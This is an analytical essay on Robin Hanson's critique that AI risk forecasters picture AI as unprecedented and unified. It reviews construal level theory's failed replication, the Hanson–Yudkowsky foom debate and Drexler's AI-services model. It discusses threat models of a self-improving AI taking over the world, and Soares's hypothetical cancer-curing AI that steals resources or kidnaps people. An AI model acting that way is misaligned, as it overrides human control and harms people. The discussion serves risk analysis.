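# The "far views" critique of AI risk forecasts: is AI unprecedented, and is it one thing?

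## What the critique says

The "far views" critique is an objection to how many people forecast the dangers of artificial intelligence. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made it in a few lines of a blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on 14 February 2019. He complained that people who worry about AI risk (the danger that very capable AI systems escape human control and do harm on a huge scale) too often dismiss the history of software and business as a guide. He wrote that they do this because they imagine AI as a "glorious new shiny unified thing without much internal structure or relation to previous things", and added in parentheses, "As predicted by far views."

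"Glorious" and "shiny" are sarcastic, but the other words have specific meanings. "New" means that AI would owe so little to earlier technology that nobody could learn much about AI by studying that technology. "Unified" means that AI would act as one agent with one set of goals, whereas Hanson expects many systems, made and used by many parties. On "without much internal structure", Hanson granted that machine learning systems, which acquire their abilities from data, have less visible structure than the programs they replaced. But he thought that even the best systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need more. "Far views" is his name for thinking about distant or hypothetical things in simple, abstract terms with few details.

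One past pattern Hanson had in mind was Marx and Engels's expectation that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. He wrote that most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow that large. The other was a similar mistake by beginning programmers, who overestimate how easy it is to build a large program without dividing it into parts.

Hanson was reacting to three reviewers of a report by Eric Drexler, who had pictured advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. The sarcastic phrase is his own gloss on what they wrote, and three reviewers are a small sample from which to describe a whole community. His passage makes three claims, which need separate evidence:

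- (a) Forecasters treat AI as having no useful precedent.
- (b) Forecasters treat AI as one entity.
- (c) They do so because of how people picture distant things.

A forecaster who treats AI as unprecedented, or as one entity, may still be right. So a second question for both claims is whether the habit Hanson describes leads to bad forecasts.

The psychological claim is the oldest of the three. Hanson first made it on 26 November 2008, in a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He had just read an article in *Science* on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think of things more abstractly the more distant they seem. Hanson inferred that people who think about the far future will be too confident, pay too much attention to unlikely global events and neglect detail and variation. He gave an everyday example in a September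 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that people say yes when asked whether they will have a happy marriage in life, but start to think of everything that still needs working out when asked whether their present relationship will go well next week.

Even if this psychology is sound, it cannot settle what AI will be like. As Hanson wrote in 2008, a bias towards seeing things a certain way "doesn't mean they aren't that way". The psychology also fits awkwardly with the rest of the critique. Hanson's 2008 list of the marks of distant thinking includes relying too much on trends, so someone thinking that way ought to extend the old trend, yet the forecasters he criticised in 2019 supposedly discard the old trends. The psychology seems to me to fit too-simple pictures of a single AI better than disregard for history.

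 Put more plainly, the theory would explain an over-simple picture of a single AI better than it would explain a disregard for history.

### Predicting from similar cases

Hanson's complaint about precedent rests on a distinction between two ways of forecasting. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, illustrates it with a textbook that he and a team set out to write for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

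The team's first guess was an inside view, extrapolated from their own plan and progress. Fox's answer supplied an outside view, a prediction based on what happened in similar past cases. The reference class is the set of cases that a forecaster counts as similar, here other teams that had written a curriculum from scratch. Kahneman says it was a fluke that Fox's figures came so close to the actual eight years. He claims only that the method gives a roughly correct answer, provided that the forecaster has chosen the class well.

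For AI, most of the argument depends on that proviso. Hanson's own reference class is the past accelerations of growth on Earth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles roughly every 15. From this series he projected a further transition, after which the economy would double every week to month. So an outside view can predict a break from business as usual, as Hanson's did. He also put the chance that the series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

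In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's main opponent, objected to the method. He accepts the outside view for a student who always plans to hand in homework ten days early and always hands it in one day early, because the next assignment closely resembles many earlier ones. But he argued that self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one homework assignment differs from the next. He also objected that people can pick the reference class that suits them. Another writer had grouped belief in an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Yudkowsky could answer by grouping AI with the origin of life and the appearance of human design, after which nothing went on as before. He called this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis".

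Yudkowsky's alternative was to reason about causes and accept loose conclusions. For example, human engineers thinking at human speed produced Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, he argued, progress should speed up regardless of the past trend, though he would not say by how much. Hanson replied that causal arguments also depend on the concepts used in them. He wanted to see how well other people had predicted things using the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving", as economists can show for their own concepts.

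I find it hard to call either man the one who ignores history.

Yudkowsky uses precedents too, so the no-precedent claim, taken literally, does not describe his view. He rejects the relevance of firms, farms and ordinary software. A fair test of the claim has to check whether those cases have been a good guide to AI so far.

### Lumpiness and foom

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress or work comes in a few large pieces rather than many small ones. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson gives locomotives as an example of low lumpiness. The best locomotives have improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps account for a small part of the total gain. He finds the same in academic citations, where the few most-cited papers in every field receive a relatively small share of the total. He allowed that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations do not capture.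 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, looked to him like a real lump, though no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. Hanson pointed out that if human-level AI is on average two centuries away and depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, it has a one in 200 chance of arriving next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on many small advances, their delays largely average out, and the total might take 10 percent more or less than expected. A simple model shows the same effect. If the work consists of *N* equal steps, one after another, each with a random waiting time, and takes *T* years on average, the standard deviation of the arrival date is *T*/√*N*. When *T* is 200, the standard deviation is 200 years with one step. With a hundred steps it is 20 years, and arrival next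 year is practically impossible. The model assumes that forecasters know *T* and how many steps remain, but they don't know either for AI.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes lumpy work from lumpy innovation. Work is lumpy if splitting its tasks among several systems would waste so much effort that one broad system does better than many narrow ones. Lumpy innovation makes AI arrive suddenly, while lumpy work makes it unified. Either can happen without the other, since one great discovery could go into a thousand separate products within a month, and a single giant system could grow out of ten thousand small improvements.

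Foom is the scenario in which AI is both sudden and single. One initially small system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on their shared blog in late 2008, and the 2019 dispute grew out of that debate. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as many people's inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. He gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent.

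Yudkowsky argued that evolution shaped brains and brains invented tools, but the tools never redesigned the brain. An AI that understood its own design, he thought, could redesign itself, and each gain would make the next one easier to find. Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed without gaining a dominant position. Hanson concluded that a few key insights need thousands of small ones around them, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the case too weak to count, because a mouse speeds up typing but leaves the hard part, having ideas, to the same brain. Engelbart's failure shows that a head start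 in tools for making tools is not enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if the tools did the inventing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of the 2019 post suggests. In their exchange, Hanson listed as common ground that machine intelligence would have "almost unprecedented impact and risk" and was already well worth considering. His complaint about novelty concerns how AI will arrive and spread, and he never denied that its impact would be enormous.

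### Why it matters for risk

If the foom scenario is right, people can influence the outcome only before it starts. Nobody can learn from a failure that ends with one system controlling the world, and no rival is strong enough to stop that system. Since nobody knows when foom would start, safety work has to begin early. Hanson told AI Impacts that this reasoning is perfectly plausible if one accepts the scenario, but that he doubts the scenario.

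If many systems progress gradually, developers may see weaker systems fail first and be able to correct the designs, and other systems and their owners may be able to resist one that goes wrong. Foom would remove both safeguards. How well they work depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between competitors, including designs that depend on a few crucial choices and early wins that help bring later ones. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow the gap, because others can copy the best. Yudkowsky added the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

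Early failures help only if people act on them, and having many AI systems offers little protection if they share the same fault or work together.

A forecaster can accept one of the two assumptions that Hanson attacks and reject the other. Yudkowsky compares AI with the origin of life, a precedent that supports a single dominant AI because, as Hanson observed, our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. That forecast treats AI as one entity but not as unprecedented. Another forecaster might expect thousands of AI systems from competing firms to trade and copy one another so fast that no earlier market or legal system offers any guidance. Peter McCluskey, one of the reviewers whom Hanson quoted, held part of this second view. He thought the novelty of the situation was a reason to distrust Drexler's extrapolation from ordinary software, but "without placing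 much confidence in any alternative", including the single agent. Proof that AI will have many makers would not refute that kind of doubt, and a good historical precedent for AI might be a precedent for monopoly.

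## Do people picture distant things too simply? The psychology and its failed replication

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman have developed construal level theory since the late 1990s. "Construing" something means forming a mental picture of it, and the theory holds that four kinds of distance all make that picture more abstract. An event can be far off in time, far away in space, socially distant because it concerns strangers or people unlike oneself, or hypothetical, meaning unlikely or merely imagined.

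Trope and Liberman argue, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Near-Far Summary*, that this happens because people have less direct experience of distant events and have to construct more of the picture themselves. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

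"Abstract" thinking here can mean thinking about why someone does something rather than how, seeing the whole rather than the parts, or sorting things into broad categories. The most widely used measure of abstraction, a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form, covers only the first of these. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each, one of how it is done and one of why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of times they pick the more abstract description, the "why". In an experiment on distance in time, researchers ask one group to imagine doing these things tomorrow and another to imagine doing them next year, then compare the average scores.

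### From far thinking to a single AI

Hanson took the theory much further. In his 2008 post *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, he made two lists and proposed that each item brings the rest of its list to mind. The near list has here, now, me and us, along with likely local events that depart from the trend, concrete details, safe and feasible acts, and familiar people whose traits vary. The far list has there, then and them, along with unlikely global events that follow the trend, abstract core features, risky but desirable acts, confident predictions, and strangers whose traits stay fixed. Hanson argued that these things mostly don't go together in reality, so associating them must distort how people picture both the present and the future.

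That post and a later one, *The Future Seems Shiny* (October 2010), contain the steps of the argument that distance makes people picture AI as one thing. When Hanson wrote them, advanced AI was distant in at least three ways: it was in the future, hypothetical, and unlike us. So we would expect people to have thought about it abstractly.

People who think abstractly use fewer, broader categories. According to the review article that prompted Hanson's argument, people who thought about a more distant event sorted objects into fewer, broader groups. Hanson inferred that people expect future beings to fall into a few sharply different types with little variation within each, like H. G. Wells's Eloi and Morlocks, or humans and robots. On this inference, people picture AI as one type whose members are much alike.

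People then give this type a character, because they tend to explain what outsiders do by lasting traits rather than circumstances. Hanson added that far thinkers overlook inner conflict and assume that values are consistent, so they picture the AIs with one stable set of goals. Far thinkers also neglect practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of coordinating any large group. Without that obstacle, many AIs with the same goals may as well be one agent. People who picture AIs this way then think, as Hanson put it, "Of course robots will war with humans".

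Finally, *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) found that people were more confident in theory-based predictions about psychology experiments when the experiments were further in the future. When predicting their own results on a distant test, people ignored whether the questions would be multiple choice and went by how well they thought they knew the subject.

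In 2008 Hanson summed up the result as a readiness to expect a global conflict with "an alien united them". In the 2010 post he also wrote that far thinkers credit future technology more to rare sparks of genius than to many people working for decades, which would make a sudden breakthrough in AI easy to imagine. He argued there that far-off things have few visible details, so people picture the future as smooth, simple, cool and blue. This is probably the source of the "shiny" in his 2019 complaint.

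The derivation is ingenious, but the experiments support only parts of it. Participants sorted objects, judged strangers and predicted test results. Hanson himself made the several further inferences needed to connect those experiments to the number of AIs someone expects.

### What 78 laboratories found

In 2008 the psychology looked reliable. In January 2009 Hanson wrote that the theory "explains most biases I know and care about". A 2015 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues estimated the effect of distance in time on abstraction at about *d* = 0.5.

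The statistic *d* is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread:

*d* = (average score when far − average score when near) / standard deviation

In the founding experiment, which Liberman and Trope published in 1998, people who imagined activities "next year" scored higher than those who imagined them "tomorrow", with an effect size of *d* = 0.92. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the "tomorrow" group 74 percent of the time. But the experiment had only 32 participants, and the 95 percent confidence interval for *d* ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

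Calderon and colleagues repeated that experiment and a 2006 experiment on distance in space, and designed two more on the same pattern to test social distance and likelihood. Reviewers commented on the plan before the labs collected any data. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 labs in 27 countries and regions collected usable answers from 11,775 people, most of them young and about 70 percent women. A computer assigned each person at random to one of the four experiments, and then to its near or far version. The results came out in April 2026.

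| Kind of distance | Near version | Far version | *d* (95% interval) | *d* in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 |
| Space | A new apartment just outside one's own city | One just outside a distant city | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 |
| Social | A person much like oneself does them | A person with little in common does them | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | No direct original |
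| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | The friend has a 5% chance of moving | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | No direct original |

Only distance in time had an effect in the direction the theory predicts, and it was tiny. Out of 19 activities, people in the "next year" group chose the abstract description for 9.41 on average, compared with 9.09 for the "tomorrow" group. With an effect this small, a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would choose more abstract descriptions than a randomly chosen person from the "tomorrow" group about 52 percent of the time.

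The result for social distance was the opposite of what the theory predicts, and a flaw in the questionnaire seems to explain it. The abstract descriptions tend to be more flattering than the concrete ones. For "greeting someone", for example, the options are "showing friendliness" and "saying hello". Participants apparently chose the more flattering descriptions for people who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant the descriptions sounded, the effect fell to 0.006. In the experiment on time, the same adjustment raised the effect to 0.12, which is slightly better for the theory.

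Distance hardly changed participants' answers, and it is hard to blame this on weak experiments. Each of the four experiments was practically certain to detect an effect of 0.23, the low end of the 2015 meta-analysis's range after a correction for bias. The questionnaire can also pick up abstraction, since answers shift strongly (*d* = 1.42) when researchers simply tell people to think in abstract or concrete terms. Participants recognised the distance too, rating the far scenarios as much further away than the near ones, by between 0.98 and 1.98.

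The small size of most earlier studies could explain why they found larger effects. Half of the earlier experiments had 70 participants or fewer, which gave them about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Small studies that reach statistical significance usually overestimate the effect, so if journals publish the significant results and researchers shelve the rest, the published average comes out far too high. Calderon and colleagues report that a 2024 preprint by Maximilian Maier and colleagues looked for this bias by reanalysing the data of the 2015 meta-analysis with a method that corrects for selective publication. The estimate dropped to nearly zero. Maier's team also found far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced.

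The correction is disputed. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the correction method pulls estimates towards zero, so a result near zero is not by itself evidence of no effect. But the surplus of positive results is a separate warning sign, and new data don't depend on the correction. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports repeating 20 randomly selected studies from this literature with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already tried and failed twice, with well over a hundred people each time, to reproduce the effect of likelihood found in groups of 20 and 34.

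One respectable positive result comes from *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, in which Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood tested 485 students at the University of California, Davis, using a preregistered analysis plan. Each student picked out the date one day or one year ahead, then spent a full minute imagining life at that point before filling in the form. Students in the far group chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, against 12.60 in the near group (*d* = 0.276). The interval runs from 0.097 to 0.455, so a true effect of a little over 0.1 would fit both this study and the multi-lab result. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 study of 897 people in which the effect was reversed, at −0.18.

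### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory replied in the same journal with a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that the project included many inattentive participants, as well as people answering in a language that was not their own. They also say that translations lost the intended meaning, that the instructions meant to create distance were weak or confusing, and that the checks on those instructions did not test what participants had actually read. They reanalyzed some of the data and ran a new experiment, and both show an effect of distance in time.

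The complaint about attention has some basis, since about 17 percent of participants, and 21.5 percent in the experiment on time, could not correctly recall which scenario they had imagined. But if careless answers were hiding a large effect, excluding those participants should have increased the estimate. When Calderon and colleagues did so, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, and its interval now just included zero.

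Bad translation doesn't seem to explain the failed replication either. The labs had independent translators translate each text back into English to check it, and the effects did not differ detectably by country or language. If bad translations had spoiled the results in some places, the English-speaking labs' results should have differed from those. This comparison can't show whether taking the study in a second language affected people's results, since labs in English-speaking countries may also have had many participants who did so.

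The defenders have a stronger argument about the checks. To avoid influencing anyone's answers, Calderon and colleagues had participants rate a scenario from an experiment they had not taken part in, and asked them directly how distant it felt. As expected, people said that next year is further away than tomorrow. But that doesn't show they had any sense of that distance while choosing between "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Spending a minute imagining next year might produce that sense where a line of instructions doesn't, which could be why Sánchez and colleagues found more of an effect. However, the labs whose participants reported the biggest difference between near and far did not get bigger effects.

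Even if the defenders are right about time, their reanalysis and new experiment don't support the theory's claims about the other three kinds of distance. A fair estimate is that distance in time makes people's thinking slightly more abstract, perhaps by 0.1 to 0.3 if they really imagine the distant date. The larger claim, that every kind of distance makes thinking more abstract, has lost most of its support.

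*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the project, encourages researchers to revise theories as evidence comes in rather than declare them dead or alive. That is reasonable advice for psychologists, but someone who wants to use the theory now to explain what other people believe about AI needs to know how large the effect is.

We can roughly estimate how strongly distance is linked to picturing AI as a single agent. A *d* of 0.08 between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of 0.04 between distance and abstraction. Suppose, generously, that abstraction has a correlation of 0.5 with the single-agent picture. If distance works only through abstraction, the two correlations multiply to give 0.02. With the result from Davis, it would be about 0.07. Either correlation is too small to explain much about why a particular person holds a particular view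 of AI.

Hanson's one remaining defense is that his derivation depends on broad categories, while the questionnaire measures whether people describe an action by why or how it is done. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction. Distance could still strongly affect how finely people divide up the future while barely affecting how they describe locking a door. Nobody has shown that, however, and Hanson trusted the whole list in 2008 because the experiments all seemed to agree.

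### Would the explanation work if the psychology did?

Even if the effects were large and reliable, the theory would still fit poorly in one respect. It says that people thinking about distant things extend trends, but the people Hanson criticises expect a break from them. Hanson offered an answer in *The Future Seems Shiny*, more than eight years before the 2019 complaint. He wrote that people imagine smooth trends within the future but readily believe theories that today's trends will stop. His example is the price of natural resources, which rarely rises, although people keep believing that resources will soon run out and prices will soar. He also thought that people may reject a picture of the future because it isn't strange enough.

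This may be true of people, but it weakens the theory a lot. If far thinkers extend trends and also expect trends to end, then neither forecast shows that someone is thinking in far mode. The experiments Hanson cited support only the claim that far thinkers extend trends. They found that people rely more on the overall trend, and less on local exceptions, when they make predictions about distant places. He offers resource prices as an example of people expecting a trend to end. That leaves a claim about style, which is that far thinkers rely on one simple rule and trust it too much, whether it predicts that a trend will continue or end.

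Judged by style, Hanson's own side does not obviously do better. "AI will be like past technology" is at least as abstract as "AI will be a single new agent", since both sum up a varied future in one line. His projection that the whole economy will come to double every week to month is global, schematic and derived from a trend, all of which are on his list of far traits. In a 2007 post, Hanson also recommended letting the outside view overrule the inside view, and quoted Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's description of the outside view as one that "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand". That advice conflicts with his critique of far thinking, which he faults for ignoring details.

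The two can be partly reconciled. A good outside view rests on many concrete past cases, even though it ignores the particulars of the new one. In a 2012 post, Hanson guessed that the most accurate futurists combine hundreds of clues, many of them weak, while the ones who get attention keep repeating a single clear idea. We can judge any forecast by that standard. A forecast of a single dominant AI that draws on computer science, economics and military history would meet it better than a forecast of ordinary progress that rests on one curve.

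Hanson did once use the theory in a way that others can check. Talking to AI Impacts in 2019, he dismissed the 40 or 50 years that people typically gave when asked how long human-level AI would take. He pointed out that the answers were about twice as long when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs. He considered the two questions nearly the same, so he thought the gap showed that the abstract answers were unreliable. His own estimate was at least a century. The gap shows that wording matters, but not which answer to trust, because machines might be able to do a job for years before laws, habits or costs let them take it over.

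Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Philosophers call rejecting a belief merely because of its origin the genetic fallacy. A man may think his house is on fire because he is anxious, and still be right. Hanson acknowledged this in 2008. He ended the 2010 post by listing ways the future might turn out just as far thinkers imagine it, and asked readers only to consider that they might expect such things "because your mind was just built to expect such things".

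Knowing the origin of a belief can still matter, and probability theory makes clear how. Let *U* stand for "AI will be unified" and *B* for "these forecasters believe that it will". The odds of *U* after learning *B* are

odds of *U* given *B* = prior odds of *U* × P(*B* given *U*) / P(*B* given not-*U*)

Suppose you start out thinking the belief has a 30 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the forecasters are twice as likely to hold the belief when it is true as when it is false, learning that they hold it should move you to odds of 6 to 7, or about 46 percent. Now suppose far thinking would lead them to the belief whether or not it is true. Their opinion then carries no information, and you should stay at 30 percent. A complete psychological explanation of the belief would therefore be a reason to disregard the forecasters' opinion, but not a reason to lower your original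 estimate.

It also would not affect whether their arguments are sound. Yudkowsky's claim about self-improving AI is right or wrong regardless of how he came to it. A defender of Hanson could reply that bias also affects which premises seem plausible. Hanson names "intelligence" as one of the broad concepts that people are too comfortable with in far mode, and an argument that treats intelligence as a single quantity might persuade people for that reason. This is a fair reason to examine the premise, but the psychology can't settle whether the premise is true.

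Hanson's account of disagreement also counts against his diagnosis. In January 2009 he argued that we disagree because we explain our own conclusions by evidence and analysis, and other people's by coarse, lasting traits such as their interests and biases. By that account, attributing people's worry about AI to "far views" is itself a far view of those people. He reconsidered the account in 2010, when new experiments suggested that people thinking abstractly pay less attention to what a stranger says. That would hardly excuse him, since it would make an abstract thinker more likely to dismiss the other side's arguments.

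### Now that AI is no longer distant

Whatever its flaws, the theory predicts how views of AI should have changed since 2008. AI was then remote in almost every way, but people now use it at work and at home and can see that different versions fail in different ways. If distance made people picture AI as a single thing, that picture should be fading, and fastest among those who work with these systems most. They should also have become less confident in their forecasts and more interested in practical details.

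Only part of AI has come near, though. A system far more capable than any in use is still hypothetical, so the same person might see today's AI as many products and tomorrow's as one mind. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to describe the AI systems of either next year or thirty years from now, then counting how many separate systems, owners and goals they mention. This would test Hanson's claim far better than any questionnaire about locking doors. Tracking opinion over the years would not be enough, because people who now describe many AIs may do so because they can see many AIs, which can be explained without a theory of distance.

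Many scholars have supposed that people fail to act on climate change because it seems to concern other places, other people and later times, and have suggested making it feel closer. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires on the Pacific Crest Trail, notes that there is little evidence that this works on its own. Behaviour is different from how people picture distant things, but this is another case where a plausible idea about distance has had little demonstrated effect.

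If the picture of a single AI does not fade, another of Hanson's ideas could explain why. In 2022 he proposed that groups hold certain things sacred, and that their members keep seeing these things in far mode, even up close, so that everyone sees them alike. Someone could apply this to people who worry about AI, but then the theory would fit whether the picture fades or persists, much as it fits both following trends and expecting them to break.

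Nearness would not guarantee a clearer view. Hanson's 2008 post lists distortions in both near and far thinking, and the near ones include a preoccupation with local, secondary concerns and with whatever is most likely right now. Someone who spends all day with an AI system that gets dates wrong and forgets instructions may find it hard to take seriously an unlikely event on a global scale. If the lists are right, familiarity could lead people to underrate a danger from AI that distance had led them to overdramatise.

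## The 2019 debate: many AI services or one agent

Hanson made his complaint while defending Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report on AI services from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that AI safety researchers had been studying the wrong kind of system. He thought they pictured advanced AI as a mind that has its own goals, plans how to reach them and improves itself. He preferred to start from what developers were already building, a growing range of products that each did a particular job.

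### AI as a collection of services

Drexler calls these products services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. His main example is a translation system, which takes in one text, produces another and then stops. Knowing a lot of chemistry, history and psychology might help it translate, and Drexler allows that it could know far more than any human. But developers would still select it for translating well with little computation, so he expects it to use that knowledge only to translate the text it is given.

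Drexler uses the term "comprehensive AI services" for a set of services that would cover every task people want done, including developing new services. He means "comprehensive" to be as broad as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can. The set as a whole would have this general ability, and no single service would need it.

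Drexler's argument depends on separating doing a task from learning to do it. People call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for performing well. Human brains do both, but Drexler points out that an expert who could no longer form new memories might still solve a hard problem. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. If a thousand self-driving cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers it a thousand times as fast as a single car would, and each car bears a thousandth of the training cost. Drexler thinks a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. The separation also helps with safety because developers can test a fixed product before they release it, whereas a system that keeps rewriting itself soon differs from the version they tested.

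Drexler agrees with the believers in foom that AI could speed up AI research enormously, because if AI can come to do any human task, it can come to do the work of AI researchers. But he sees that work as many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, searching for better network designs, writing benchmarks and consulting customers, none of which requires every skill. Separate systems could do these tasks, and each improvement would feed into the tools for making the next one, without any system modifying itself. A self-improving agent would need all the same abilities in one autonomous system, which Drexler thinks would be harder to build and would offer buyers nothing extra. He concludes that advanced AI research could produce such agents but doesn't need them.

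Drexler did not claim that services would make AI safe, because services that can develop anything can develop dangerous agents. He expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, and he hoped that people would by then have very capable security services to contain them. He also warned that services working together might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He thought his model was compatible with strong centralisation, since one company could own every service, whereas Hanson emphasises many separate suppliers.

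### Curing cancer as a set of services

Drexler tested his model on an example from a paper by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources, covering the land with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on.

In Drexler's model, separate AI services each do part of a job, and no system is given all of it. If the job is to develop a drug for one kind of tumour, one service models the tumour's biology and suggests molecules that might interfere with it. Others design the experiments, run the laboratory equipment and analyse the results. Other services compare rival projects and estimate what each would cost and how it would affect patients, while competing services look for flaws in the proposals. People decide which projects to fund, regulators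 decide whether human trials may begin, and doctors and patients choose the treatment. AI can help with these decisions too. For example, a model trained to predict what people approve of could pick out the few points in a long research plan that would trouble them. The law already requires much of this human oversight, so Drexler counts it as part of the job.

Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, agreed that breaking up the job would avoid some bad outcomes. An AI left alone to cure cancer might misjudge what people want and offer to freeze patients or upload their minds to computers. But he expected the human checks to delay a cure by hours or perhaps months, compared with an agent working alone. He thought most people would accept this, and he could not think of a realistic case in which such a delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, though he found the cancer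 example "close enough to be unsettling". Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so a month's delay could mean hundreds of thousands more deaths. A government or company that trusted its agent would have a serious humanitarian argument for skipping the checks.

### Why one firm does not make everything

Hanson saw the dispute between Drexler and his critics as a question of how lumpy the work is, which economists have long studied in the case of firms. Marx and Engels forecast that a monopolist would take over each industry and that a few firms would then run everything. Hanson compared this forecast to the common expectation that wars will end with one empire ruling the world.

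The economist Frank Knight argued in 1933 that because monopoly is profitable, firms have a powerful incentive to keep expanding, so something must be stopping them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists the explanations economists have offered since, most of which involve the difficulty of coordinating people.

The best-known explanation comes from Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if people can trade with each other. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) summarises his answer: a firm forms where organising work internally costs less than arranging it through a market. Oliver Williamson later named three things that affect this choice: how specialised the necessary investments are, how hard it is to specify and monitor a contract, and how often the transaction recurs. For example, a carmaker can easily buy printer paper, which suppliers can also sell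 to others, but its door handles may require a machine that can't make anything else. Once a supplier has paid for that machine, the carmaker can threaten to leave unless the price comes down. A supplier who foresees this may refuse to build the machine, so the carmaker may have to make the handles itself.

Economists call this choice "make or buy", and *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) gives a simple formula for it in a study of legal services. Suppose a company needs *q* units of some kind of legal work each year. An outside firm charges *p* per unit. Doing it in-house costs *c* per unit, plus a fixed *F* per year to maintain the necessary knowledge and oversight. If *p* is greater than *c*, the company should do the work itself when

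*q* ≥ *F* / (*p* − *c*)

Suppose an outside firm charges $500 to review a contract, while in-house lawyers would cost a company $300 per contract plus $200,000 a year. Doing the work in-house is cheaper if the company has more than 1,000 contracts a year. Now suppose AI cuts the in-house costs to $100 per contract plus $100,000 a year. If the outside price stays the same, the threshold falls to 250 contracts, and many more companies will do the work themselves. But if outside firms also use AI and cut their price to $150, the threshold rises to 2,000. So AI can lead companies to do more work in-house or less, depending on how much outside prices fall.

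Large firms are also hard to manage from the top. In Williamson's 1967 model, which *The Headless Firm* (2026) applies to AI, managers lose some control at every level of the hierarchy. If 90 percent of what the people at the top intend survives each level, only 53 percent survives six levels. Beyond some size, this loss outweighs the gains from growing.

Hanson concludes from this literature that firms tend to do better by making in-house the things that need close coordination with their core decisions or are hard to buy under a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He thinks the same rule should apply to AI, so anyone who expects one system to do everything has to explain why splitting up the work would be so inefficient.

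Hanson cites no survey for his claim about what most scholars think of unregulated firms, and Coase's theory supports a weaker conclusion. It explains why one firm does not make everything, but it doesn't predict how large firms should be. An economy with three firms in each industry would fit the theory as well as one with three thousand. No one can observe how large unregulated firms would grow in a modern economy, either. American law has restricted monopolies since 1890, which should keep firms smaller. Hanson lists other policies that make technology firms larger, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

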